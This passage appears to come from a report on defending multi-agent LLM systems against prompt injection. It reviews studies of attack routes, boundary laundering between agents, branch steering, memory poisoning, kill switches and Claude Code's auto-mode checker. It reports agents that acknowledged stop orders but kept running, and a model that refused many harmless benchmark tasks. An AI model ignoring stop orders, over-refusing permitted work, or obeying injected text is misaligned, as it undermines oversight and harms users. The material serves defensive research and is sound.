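An obvious defence is to make agents suspicious of each other. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured the drawbacks of doing this. Seven agents ran a simulated research laboratory, and an attacker sent one of them a message meant to make the group sabotage it. Some agents had standing instructions to watch for suspicious messages. Others had a "vaccine", a false memory of refusing an unrelated attack. Each defence had a passive version, in which the agent only refuses, and an active version, in which it also warns the others.

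To measure cooperation, the team gave agents unusual but harmless requests in a separate test and counted how many they accepted. These are averages over five OpenAI models:

| Defence | Runs without sabotage | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instructions | 87% | 52% |
| Active instructions | 88% | 61% |
| Passive false memory | 83% | 88% |
| Active false memory | 90% | 88% |

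The instructions made the group safer but much less useful. In the most extreme case, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o prevented sabotage in all 36 runs under active instructions, but it accepted only 17 percent of harmless requests, down from 92 percent. The false memories improved safety by a similar amount without that loss, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Each figure in the middle column is based on 180 runs, too few to rank the better defences reliably.

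Accepting odd requests is also only a rough measure of how well agents work together. But the shop would have the same problem if its email agent refused any instruction that looked unusual, because some of the manager's real requests will be unusual too. A test that counted only blocked attacks would miss these refusals of real requests.

### Fourteen routes and four defences

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) compared 14 attack routes within a system of six agents that processed financial documents. One agent was an orchestrator, and the other five handled retrieval, code, analysis, compliance checks and output. Paul and Nandy tried 50 attack texts on each route and counted an attempt as successful if the target acted outside its permitted scope. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest success rate among the three for each route.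 The results are therefore worst cases for old models and do not describe current ones.

The table groups the routes by where the attack enters. The top row is the system with only its prompts as protection.

| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages between agents | Orchestrator's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
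| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Restricted tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Message signing gives every message a cryptographic signature and a record of the agents and task that produced it. The receiving agent quarantines anything unsigned. This prevents planted text from being accepted as a message from another agent. It should do less against a hijacked agent, which can still sign its messages correctly, so the drop from 31 to 2.8 percent is surprisingly large.

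**Sanitising** checks text whenever it enters or leaves an agent. Software enforces the expected format and a maximum length, and a small classifier checks for instructions in text that should contain only data. This was the best defence against attacks in tool outputs, but it had no effect on attacks in messages between agents, although it checked those messages too.

The classifier also wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of harmless material. Paul and Nandy say a typical job involves 15 messages between agents. If the error rate applies to each message independently, about 30 percent of harmless jobs would trigger at least one false alarm. In a large swarm, even a fairly accurate check at every hand-off could interrupt most of the work.

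With **restricted tools**, a gateway outside the models lets each agent use only the tools its role requires. In the tests, the gateway blocked every attempt to use a forbidden tool, but more than a third of attacks through tool outputs still succeeded because a hijacked agent can do damage with the tools it is allowed.

**Anomaly detection** uses a separate monitoring agent that compares messages with a record of which agents normally write to which, how often and in what order. In the shop, it would notice if the database agent wrote directly to the email agent. It might miss a malicious request that passed through the orchestrator as usual.

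Paul and Nandy report that the four defences together cut the overall success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 percent. Their starting figure is weighted by the number of routes, but weighting the bottom row of their results the same way gives 3.2 percent, so one of the published numbers seems to be wrong. The reduction is large either way, and the defences added only about 5 percent to the running time. But the attackers had revised their texts to get past the agents' prompts, not these defences, and Paul and Nandy acknowledge that an attacker who adapted to the defences might do better.

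### Whether specialised agents confine the damage

Supporters of multi-agent designs can reply that a single agent with every tool is worse. The shop's database agent can't send email, so an injection that hijacks it must also work on two more agents before any data leaves. Suppose it works on each of the three half the time, independently. The attack then succeeds in one run in eight, compared with one in two against a single agent.

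As with filters, this advantage shrinks if the agents tend to fail on the same text. It shrinks further if several agents read material from strangers, because the attacker then has more places to start. Restricting tools helps only when the attacker needs a tool that no agent along the route is allowed to use. In Naik and colleagues' system, the database agent could only read data and the email agent could only send messages, but the attacker needed only those two abilities.

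*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* reports tests by Unit 42, part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells AI security products. The researchers attacked a sample application on Amazon Bedrock, a commercial platform. The application had a supervisor managing three agents, which forecast energy use, advised on solar panels and balanced demand. The researchers acted as ordinary users of the application's chatbot, so this was direct injection, and they left Bedrock's protections off.

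The attacks made agents reveal their instructions and tools, and made the solar-panel agent file a fraudulent support ticket for a refund and account credits. Filing tickets was part of that agent's job, so restricting it to its own tools did not prevent the attack. The restriction did mean that the attacker could directly do no more than file a ticket, and the loss would depend on how the company handled it.

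Turning on Bedrock's built-in guardrail against prompt attacks stopped all the attacks. This result supports filtering rather than specialisation, but the evidence is fairly weak because Unit 42 gives no success rates and does not describe revising the attacks to get past the guardrail.

Dividing work among specialised agents confines damage more reliably when the last agent does not rely on the others to decide what is allowed. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, using a chain in which one agent reviews proposed actions and another carries them out. They replaced the reviewer with a compromised version that approved everything. Every unsafe action went ahead when there were no further checks, but none did when ordinary software compared each action with a written list of permitted actions. Checking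 signatures alone did not stop any unsafe actions, because the attacker held the signing key.

The list matched the researchers' judgement on all 60 test tasks, so the zero result shows that a correct rule still works when the reviewer is compromised. Writing such a rule for the shop would be harder, because its email agent's job is to email customers.

In another test, Safin and colleagues left the reviewer intact and planted a forged approval in a document. No unsafe action resulted, but the forgery led the reviewer to block 49 percent of legitimate tasks. Adding a filter agent to remove such claims before the reviewer saw them cut that share to 7 percent. With the filter, the reviewer also approved about 4 percent of unsafe tasks, up from none, but the independent check blocked those.

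## Keeping instructions and data apart when agents delegate

Safin and colleagues checked every action against one fixed list of permitted actions. A language model could instead write a new list for each of the shop manager's requests, before any agent reads text from a stranger. If ordinary software then blocks any action not on that list, an injection in the delivery notes can't add a step, even if a filter misses it.

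*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that models are unlikely to be dependable against powerful attackers, so developers should harden the system around them with established security techniques, including a strict separation of instructions from data.

### A planner that never reads the data

The basic design has two models. As Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, described it, a privileged model has the tools and reads only what the user writes. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes requests between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email:

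1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under a name, such as VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

The privileged model, which has the tools, sees only the names, so an injection in the email can corrupt the summary but can't reach that model.

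Willison allowed one exception, which lets the quarantined model send back an answer from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them. A filter agent that returns only "allow" or "block" would qualify. An attacker might still fool the filter into the wrong verdict, but couldn't use it to pass the injection on.

Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and unpleasant to use, and it fails if a single mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. The quarantined model also remains open to injection. If the manager asks the system to send an invoice to the address in a customer's latest email, the quarantined model has to read that address, and an injection could make it return a different one even though the plan is correct.

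### CaMeL

Google DeepMind addressed this gap in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, the planner (the privileged model) writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and stores the quarantined model's answers as variables. It also tags each value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a security policy checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

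For the shop, the planner could write a program that fetches the late orders, has the quarantined model draft an email about each one, and sends each draft to the address on its order. Text in the delivery notes could not add another call to the program. If the program gave the quarantined model the whole list at once, an injection might still get other customers' details into a draft. A policy could block that email, because the draft's tags would show that it came partly from records the recipient may not read.

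The first of these protections is control-flow integrity, which Peters-Gill and colleagues define as confining a system to a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. The plan is a program that determines which tool the system calls next for any results the tools might return. Untrusted data can therefore select a branch that the planner has already written, but it can't create a new one. CaMeL gives a single agent control-flow integrity even with no policies switched on. The policies protect the data that flows through the plan.

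Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used a proof assistant, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to work out what various designs guarantee. Dongol compares an agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks nothing that the imaginary one would not. One simple defence passes this test under stated assumptions. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the software permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call. But the shop has to send emails after reading the order records, so this defence would stop that work as well as the attack. The two-model design keeps the tools available, but an injection can still corrupt an answer that the plan later uses.

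CaMeL's security also depends on what the model has to write. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) compared CaMeL with three other defences on 15 open-weight models, most of them small. In CaMeL, the model writes a program. In the other defences, the agent's own model writes a permission policy, a graph of planned tool calls or a checklist, which software then enforces. Of 13,935 attacks on each defence, 20 succeeded against CaMeL and between 214 and 676 against the others. A faulty program usually fails to run, which leaves the user's task undone, whereas a faulty permission lets the attack through.

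### How protection is lost between agents

CaMeL protects one agent, but a system can be unsafe even when every agent in it runs CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues built an example with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent that can send emails and Slack messages. All three run CaMeL, with GPT-5.2 as both the planner and the quarantined model. The user asks the system to send a summary of all job applicants' information to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker has planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the information to an outside address.

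1. The orchestrator's planner sees only the user's request. It writes a program that gets the records from the database agent, has the quarantined model summarise them and asks the notification agent to send the summary to Julie.
2. The database agent's planner sees only the orchestrator's request and writes a program that queries the table. The records come back as a value that no planner reads.
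3. The quarantined model summarises the records, and the injection survives in the summary.
4. The orchestrator's program inserts the summary into a sentence that asks the notification agent to send it to Julie.
5. The notification agent treats the whole sentence as its user's request. Its planner reads the injection as part of that request and writes a program with two calls, the Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker.

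The orchestrator and the database agent follow the same programs with or without the injection, and the notification agent carries out what it treats as its user's request. The failure happens at the hand-off, where a value that one agent treated as untrusted becomes another agent's instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Willison warned of something similar in a 2023 post, that a model's output can carry an injection into the next model in a chain.

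Protecting each agent separately still has some value. When Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated Naik and colleagues' attack with CaMeL on every agent, the attack failed in all five trials. The planner never read the public table, so text in that table couldn't cause it to query the private one.

### Why the problem is general

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that the counterexample extends beyond one system. They consider agents arranged in a tree. The user talks to the agent at the top, and every other agent has one parent, which calls it like a tool and receives an answer. They claim that any such system with at least two agents, and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, lacks control-flow integrity, even if every agent has that property.

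The proof assumes that the agents are reasonably flexible (the expressivity assumption). This has two parts, in which "tool" includes any agent that another agent can call:

- (i) For each tool an agent has, some request leads the agent to call it and return the result.
- (ii) For any two of an agent's tools, or the same tool used twice, some request leads the agent to call the first and then call the second with an input that depends on the first one's result.

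Suppose an agent *A* has a tool that returns untrusted data. Since the system is a tree with more than one agent, *A* has a parent or a child.

**If *A* has a child,** then by (ii) some request leads *A* to call the tool and then brief the child with text that depends on the result. The child's planner treats the briefing as trusted, so its plan depends on untrusted data.

**If *A* has a parent,** then by (i) some request leads *A* to return the tool's result to the parent. By (ii), some request to the parent leads it to call *A*, receive that result, and then call *A* again with a briefing that depends on the result. *A*'s second plan then depends on untrusted data. In the shop, this could happen if the orchestrator asked the database agent for late orders and then asked it to look into something it had found.

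The assumption is mild, because an orchestrator that could never tell one agent what another had found would be of little use. The proof shows only that some request exposes the system. Most requests may not, and an exposed planner may still ignore the injection. The proof also suggests a remedy, which is to restrict what a parent may put in a briefing so that part (ii) no longer holds.

### Two channels

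Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each call between agents into two parts. The `message` is an instruction that the child's planner reads. The `variables` are named values that the planner never sees and that the child's program fetches by name while it runs.

In the job-applicant case, the orchestrator would pass the notification agent an instruction to send the attached summary to Julie, with the summary itself as a variable. The notification agent's planner would then write a program with a single Slack call. Julie might receive a summary containing a strange instruction, but that instruction would not have reached any planner.

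The orchestrator's prompt includes an instruction to pass data this way, but the guarantee holds even if the orchestrator doesn't follow it. CaMeL's interpreter tracks which values come from tool results, and the multi-CaMeL version requires that no `message` depend on any of them. The multi-CaMeL version also keeps the tags on values as they pass between agents, so a policy can apply to the whole system.

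The first rule is enough for control-flow integrity. The top agent's plan depends only on the user's request, and each child's plan depends only on a message that contains no tool results. If we insert each child's plan where its parent calls it, we get one large plan for the whole system, and no part of that plan depends on untrusted text.

This argument assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, but CaMeL's current interpreter does not. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that it updates a variable's tags only on the branch that the program takes. Suppose the orchestrator's program sets a message to "send an apology" and changes it to "offer a replacement" if the quarantined model reports a complaint of damage. If the model reports no such complaint, the interpreter skips the change, and the message keeps its trusted tag even though a customer's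 text helped to determine it. The attacker can only choose between two messages that the planner wrote, but the example shows that the rule can miss a dependency.

Garby and colleagues found a second leak, which arises because CaMeL retries after a failure. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated retries can reveal all of it. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, so it avoids this leak but still has the first. Garby and colleagues also built their own agent on an interpreter whose information tracking they have proved sound. The agent resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks on a set of banking tasks.

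### What the tests found

To test multi-CaMeL, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office, banking, travel and Slack tasks while some tool results contain injections. Their version, MultiAgentDojo, divides the tools for each kind of work among two to four sub-agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 cases with attacks for each model and setup. The table shows the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal.

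| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the 12.9 percent. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so its results can't show how much protection CaMeL adds.

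With CaMeL on each agent, attacks succeeded in about nine of 4,745 cases (0.2 percent), all through boundary laundering. In one, the user asked for feedback on two people's websites, and the orchestrator copied text from one of the websites into its briefing to the Slack agent. The measured benefit of the two channels therefore comes from only about nine attacks, and the proof is better evidence for them than the benchmark. The 0.2 percent probably understates the danger of leaving the channels out, because AgentDojo's attacks were static and written for single agents. An attacker who knew how the agents were arranged could target the hand-off between them.

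Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, show how much test results depend on the choice of attacks. They took 40 AgentDojo office cases, none of which succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna even without a defence. They then had a model rewrite the cases so that each attack stayed on the user's topic, took effect only under a stated condition and changed the content of an action instead of adding a new one. Seven of the rewritten attacks succeeded against the undefended model, and one got past CaMeL.

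Rewording an injection helps an adaptive attacker less against CaMeL than against a filter, because CaMeL's control-flow integrity doesn't depend on the wording. The attacker would more likely target the values the plan uses, the plan's branches, or gaps in the interpreter's tracking.

### What the separation costs

A planner that can't see data has to write a complete program before any tool returns a result. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how much this reduces task completion on MultiAgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks and on AssetOpsBench, in which an orchestrator and four specialist agents answer questions about industrial equipment. They excluded 29 AssetOpsBench tasks that were impossible as written, leaving 112. The table shows the share of tasks completed.

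| Model | AssetOpsBench, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
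| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, CaMeL itself lowered scores by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and the second channel lowered them by another 3.2. Stronger models tend to lose less in total. GPT-5.5 lost 8 points, while Flash Lite lost 37.5. But the trend is not consistent, since Fable 5 had the best score without CaMeL and still lost about 20 points.

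Refusals make MultiAgentDojo's results for Fable 5 harder to interpret. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the model refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark's environment with attacks. Since it completed 67 tasks in the setup without CaMeL, it must have refused some of the 52 in only some setups. On the remaining 45, its completion rate fell from 91 to 84 percent under multi-CaMeL, a much smaller drop than older models had. Refusals may also lower a model's attack success rate, because an attacker can't hijack a task that the agent won't start.

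Most of the failures came from committing to a plan too early. Sometimes a tool's result showed that the task needed another step, and the program had no branch for it. In other cases, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the right machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, which the orchestrator's program used without detecting the mismatch. The planners also needed a description of every tool's output format, which ordinary agents can work out from the output itself.

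Other studies give mixed evidence on whether better models will remove this drawback. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that click and type on a screen. On 60 tasks, the choice of planner affected the results a good deal, while the choice of model operating the screen hardly did, so better planners should help. But the plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for anything that might appear on the screen.

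Xu and colleagues found no overall link between a model's capability and how often its CaMeL programs failed to run. On average, the models completed 24.9 percent of harmless tasks with CaMeL and 59.4 percent without it. CaMeL also more than tripled token use. With one model, 68 percent of runs ended without a working program. Thirteen of the 15 models had 12 billion parameters or fewer, so these results matter most to developers who want to run agents on their own hardware.

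In Chang and colleagues' test on 40 tasks with rewritten attacks, CaMeL let one attack through and completed only 27.5 percent of the tasks. PromptArmor, a filter that uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, let three through and completed 90 percent. The difference in successful attacks is too small to show which defence is more secure, but the difference in completed work is large. The filter might be the better choice for a shop that mostly sends routine emails. CaMeL makes more sense where one successful attack would do serious harm.

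Peters-Gill and colleagues did all their runs with CaMeL's policies switched off, so the drawbacks in the table come from control-flow integrity alone. Garby and colleagues found that switching the policies on halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed.

### What untrusted data can still decide

Some requests don't fit this design. If the manager tells the system to do whatever a supplier's email asks, no planner can write the steps in advance, because they are in the untrusted text.

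Even when the plan is fixed, untrusted data can determine which of its branches an agent follows. Foerster and colleagues named this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. The attacker misled the agent about what was on the page without needing to give it a new instruction.

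In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) tested these attacks on tasks that included bank transfers and changes to medical doses. The attacks succeeded 94.4 percent of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5 percent of the time against one with a separate planner and reader, so the separation made almost no difference.

Their remedy, COBRA, limits which sites the agent may contact, which tools it may use and what values it may send. It sets these limits for each branch before the agent reads anything. With them in place, no attack succeeded, and the system kept 97 percent of the two-model agent's performance on harmless tasks. However, the team built the benchmark to test COBRA's own components, and counted an attack as successful only if the harmful action broke one of the limits. The result therefore doesn't cover attacks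 that deceive the agent without breaking a limit.

Suppose the shop's manager asks the system to refund customers whose parcels arrived damaged. A customer who falsely reports damage will get a refund. Limits could cap the refund at the price of the order and allow it to go only to the original card, but they wouldn't show whether the parcel was damaged.

CapLite, which Xu and colleagues propose, is stricter and allows an action only if the user's request states every recipient, amount and destination. None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against it, and it completed 28.1 percent of harmless tasks, slightly more than CaMeL. But the shop's manager doesn't list the late customers' addresses, so CapLite would have to ask for confirmation of each one.

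Branch steering also affects filter agents. If a program sends an email only after a filter returns "allow", the filter's verdict determines which branch runs. Control-flow integrity limits an attacker who fools the filter to actions already in the plan, but it doesn't make the filter harder to fool.

### Peers that share notes

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, where a parent calls a child and the child answers. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to an agent with several parents if each new parent starts a fresh session. Otherwise, the agent's planner might read untrusted text left over from earlier sessions. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave for future work systems where peers message each other directly or share a memory. Such systems may have no agent at the top whose plan governs the rest, and no clear hand-off where software could apply the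 rule. Dongol's proofs don't cover systems of several agents.

This leaves out the group-chat arrangement that Kilo describes, and running CaMeL on each agent would not solve the problem. An injection in a peer's note can change an agent's plan if the agent's planner can read the note. But if the planner can't read it, the agent can't adjust its plan to what the peer has discovered, and allowing such adjustments is the main reason to have agents share notes. A developer who wants the guarantee has to put the agents under an orchestrator and accept a less flexible system.

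Memory that persists between sessions creates a similar problem even for a single agent. Chang and colleagues note that a malicious rule from an untrusted source, once stored, may return later as trusted guidance. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes how this can happen without the attacker writing to the memory. The agent reads a planted web page, summarises it and saves the summary under its own name. Checking signatures doesn't help, because the agent did write the entry.

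One proposed defence records which earlier memory entries influenced each new one, and how strongly. If a chain of strong links leads from an entry back to an outside source, the agent can still recall the entry, but the software won't let the agent use it to justify a sensitive action. In scripted tests, this stopped all three kinds of memory attack, while signatures alone stopped one. Testing against attackers who adapt to the defence was left for later work.

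The weak point is measuring influence. CaMeL's interpreter can follow a value through a program, but nothing can follow it exactly through a summary written by a language model, so Ouyang and Hou have to estimate the links. One of their methods asks a second language model, so the defence again relies on a model's judgement. In one simulation, the estimated link also weakened by 30 percent with each further summary, from 0.9 at the first to about 0.22 at the fifth. A system that ignored links weaker than 0.3 could no longer trace the text to its source at the fifth summary.

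*MAP-Graph* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies provenance to memory that several agents share. It records agents, sources, memories and actions in one graph, and uses the graph to decide what each agent may read or do. On 2,700 synthetic tasks, it had an overall success rate of 95 percent but made exactly the right decision in only 73 percent. MAP-Graph therefore falls well short of the guarantee that multi-CaMeL offers for a tree of agents.

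## Stopping a malicious action in time

Separating instructions from data limits what an attacker can add to an agent's plan. But a plan can still permit some harmful actions, and agents that share notes as peers have no single plan for software to enforce. In those cases, the defence depends on a kill switch that stops the action before it does harm, without blocking too much legitimate work.

### From one refused call to a full halt

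A kill switch can act at five levels. In the online shop, they would work like this:

| Response | What it does in the shop | What a false alarm costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one tool call | Blocks a single email, and the email agent carries on | One retry |
| Drop a branch of work | Abandons the order with the suspicious delivery notes | One customer hears nothing |
| Isolate an agent | Cuts the database agent off from the others | Every task that needs order data waits |
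| Revoke credentials | Makes the mail server refuse the email agent | No mail goes out until someone restores access |
| Halt the run | Stops all the agents | The manager has to work out who already got an email, then start again |

Dropping a branch can also save time. In *ChannelGuard*, Hossain and colleagues stopped calling the model on a branch once a gate had blocked its text. Runs under direct attack finished about four times faster on one small model and three times faster on another.

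Isolating an agent means controlling its messages as well as its tools. Claude Code's checker reviews each message between agents before delivering it, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation. When a sub-agent finishes, the checker also reviews everything it did, because an injection may have hijacked it partway through. If something looks wrong, Claude Code adds a warning but still passes the result to the agent that assigned the work. Strict isolation would withhold the result and anything the sub-agent had written to shared memory.

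Revoking an agent's credentials works even if the agent keeps running. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested this with canary credentials, which are fake keys that no honest user should need. Any agent that used one lost access for 15 minutes. In one test, three of five attacking agents used the fake key. The system refused their next 58 requests while the other agents kept their access. The shop could plant a fake key among its records to expose a hijacked database agent.

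Software outside the model has to stop an agent, because agents don't reliably stop when told to. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check and, after their first or second command, sent them an order to stop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini didn't stop in any of 40 runs. They never mentioned the order when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 percent of runs. A program that ended the agent's loop when the order appeared stopped all 120 runs across six models.

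These are older models, and newer ones may obey more often. But a stop order in a command's output looks just like an injection, so an agent trained to resist injections should ignore it. A hijacked agent is also the least likely to cooperate.

### Before the action or after it

Checking an action such as a payment before it runs can prevent it, while halting the agent afterwards can only limit what it does next. Suppose a hijacked email agent starts sending fraudulent messages to 600 customers, one per second, and an alarm halts it after ten seconds. The halt spares 590 of them. If the agent instead sends the whole customer list to the attacker in one email, the attacker already has the list by the time the agent is halted.

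The delay before an alarm usually matters more than the delay after it. In a test on Google Cloud, Ghifiardi's system refused an attacker's request at most 303 milliseconds after the start of the login that set off the alarm. After the cutoff, a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. But the attacking agents in the group test took 39 to 59 seconds to use the fake key after receiving it, and there was nothing to react to until they did. Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, a post for the security company Tracebit, writes that frontier agents can take full control of a cloud account within minutes, so a minute's delay can be harmful.

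Ghifiardi also compared the trap with fixing the weakness it replaced, which was an exposed key. A small model stole the records in all 20 sessions when the real key was exposed and in none when it wasn't. Adding the trap identified the attacker in 19 of 20 sessions but prevented no further thefts.

A check before execution helps only if the software waits for the answer. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents, using small programs with no language model so that the results depended only on the framework. Five of the six can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five the pause held up only the branch that asked for approval, and other actions in the same step went ahead. If the shop's orchestrator started an email together with a refund that needed approval, the email could go out while the manager was still deciding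 on the refund.

On one of the frameworks, LangGraph, Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the pause went ahead, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did. Cancelling a run was also unreliable, because on every framework at least one ordinary kind of tool call could still take effect after the software had reported the run as cancelled.

When real models chose the actions, the problem appeared in 215 of 1,200 runs on tasks that Khan had written to make it possible. It didn't arise on more realistic customer-service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time. Khan also showed that an injection can cause it.

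Khan proposes routing every action through a gate outside the framework. The gate holds actions during a pause, cancels rejected ones and blocks any that arrive after a halt. It added about a millisecond to each action and prevented every failure Khan had measured. But a tool with its own route to the outside world would bypass it, and the gate still relies on something else to decide which actions to stop.

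Having a language model check every action takes much longer than a millisecond, so designers often reserve such checks for actions that are hard to undo. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the user's project without a check, since the user can review and reverse the edits. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives reversible actions a weight of 1 if they affect only the user and 3 if they affect others. Irreversible actions get a weight of 9 if they affect only the user and 27 if they affect others or move money. The exact weights are a matter of judgement, but they suggest where a delay is worthwhile. The shop's emails belong in the last group, because nobody can reliably take back an email.

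### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. As an illustration, suppose a system handles a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 99 percent of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It stops 990 attacks and misses 10. It also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 harmless requests. The share of alarms that are real is

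990 / (990 + 4,995) ≈ 0.165

or about one in six.

Catching every attack would add only ten real alarms and barely change the share of alarms that are real. Halving the rate of wrong flags would raise that share to 28 percent. The rarity of attacks matters even more. If only 10 of the million requests were malicious, about one alarm in 500 would be real.

An automatic response is justified when the harm it prevents in one real attack exceeds the harm it does in five false alarms. Refusing a single tool call is usually justified, because after a false alarm the agent only has to retry. Halting a whole run often isn't. If each false halt costs the shop $100 in staff time, an automatic halt is worthwhile only where a successful attack would cost more than about $500. A leak of the full customer list would probably cost far more than that, but one misdirected delivery notice would not.

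At two minutes each, people would need about 200 hours to review all 5,985 alarms, and the flagged actions would have to wait. A slower automatic check on flagged requests would be more practical. Suppose it cleared 95 percent of the false alarms but also mistakenly cleared 5 percent of the real ones. About 940 real and 250 false alarms would remain, so roughly four in five would be real, but the system would miss about 60 attacks instead of 10. Anthropic also accepted more missed attacks in exchange for fewer false alarms when it added a second stage to auto mode's checker.

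### The evidence from auto mode

Auto mode is the best-documented kill switch in production. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode by default on every plan. When the checker refuses an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. It keeps working until the checker has refused three actions in a row or twenty in the session.

False alarms are the main reason for this design. The full checker blocks 0.4 percent of ordinary actions. If those mistakes were independent, about a third of honest runs with 100 actions would contain at least one. A system that halted at the first block would lose all of those runs.

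The drawback is that a hijacked agent gets more tries, so the number of refusals a system tolerates affects its security as well as its convenience. In Anthropic's simulations, 5.7 percent of attempts to steal data got past the checker. If each attempt independently had that chance, at least one of three would succeed 16 percent of the time, and at least one of twenty would succeed 69 percent of the time. The real risk is probably lower, because a checker that refuses one action should tend to refuse similar ones. Anthropic has also since put data theft in a category that the checker should never approve.

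Anthropic tested auto mode against the human approval it replaces. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced one approval prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 percent of the time, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

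The testers may have taken less care than usual because they knew they were in a study, though not what it measured, and weren't working on their own projects. But Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts in ordinary work, which suggests that many don't read each one closely either.

Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those, so asking people to approve whatever auto mode allowed would have helped little. Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have run. The study doesn't measure resistance to injection, because the vendor inserted the commands directly.

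Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the checker with synthetic attacks placed in real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent across the attacks Apollo had shared and a second set Apollo had withheld. Anthropic warns that these attacks were deliberately difficult, so the rate doesn't apply to normal use.

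For prompt injection itself, Anthropic relies mostly on the commissioned test in which none of the 720 attempts on each Claude model succeeded. That test does not show how many attacks the checker would stop if the model failed.

*Ajar* comes closer to an answer because it tests defences on actions that the agent never proposed itself. Sharma and colleagues used the tasks in AgentDojo and gave each defence's checker the tool calls that each attack would need. Auto mode allowed all the calls needed for 74 of 581 attacks, or 13 percent. CaMeL did so for 16 of 609, and three other defences each did so for between 25 and 46 of 609.

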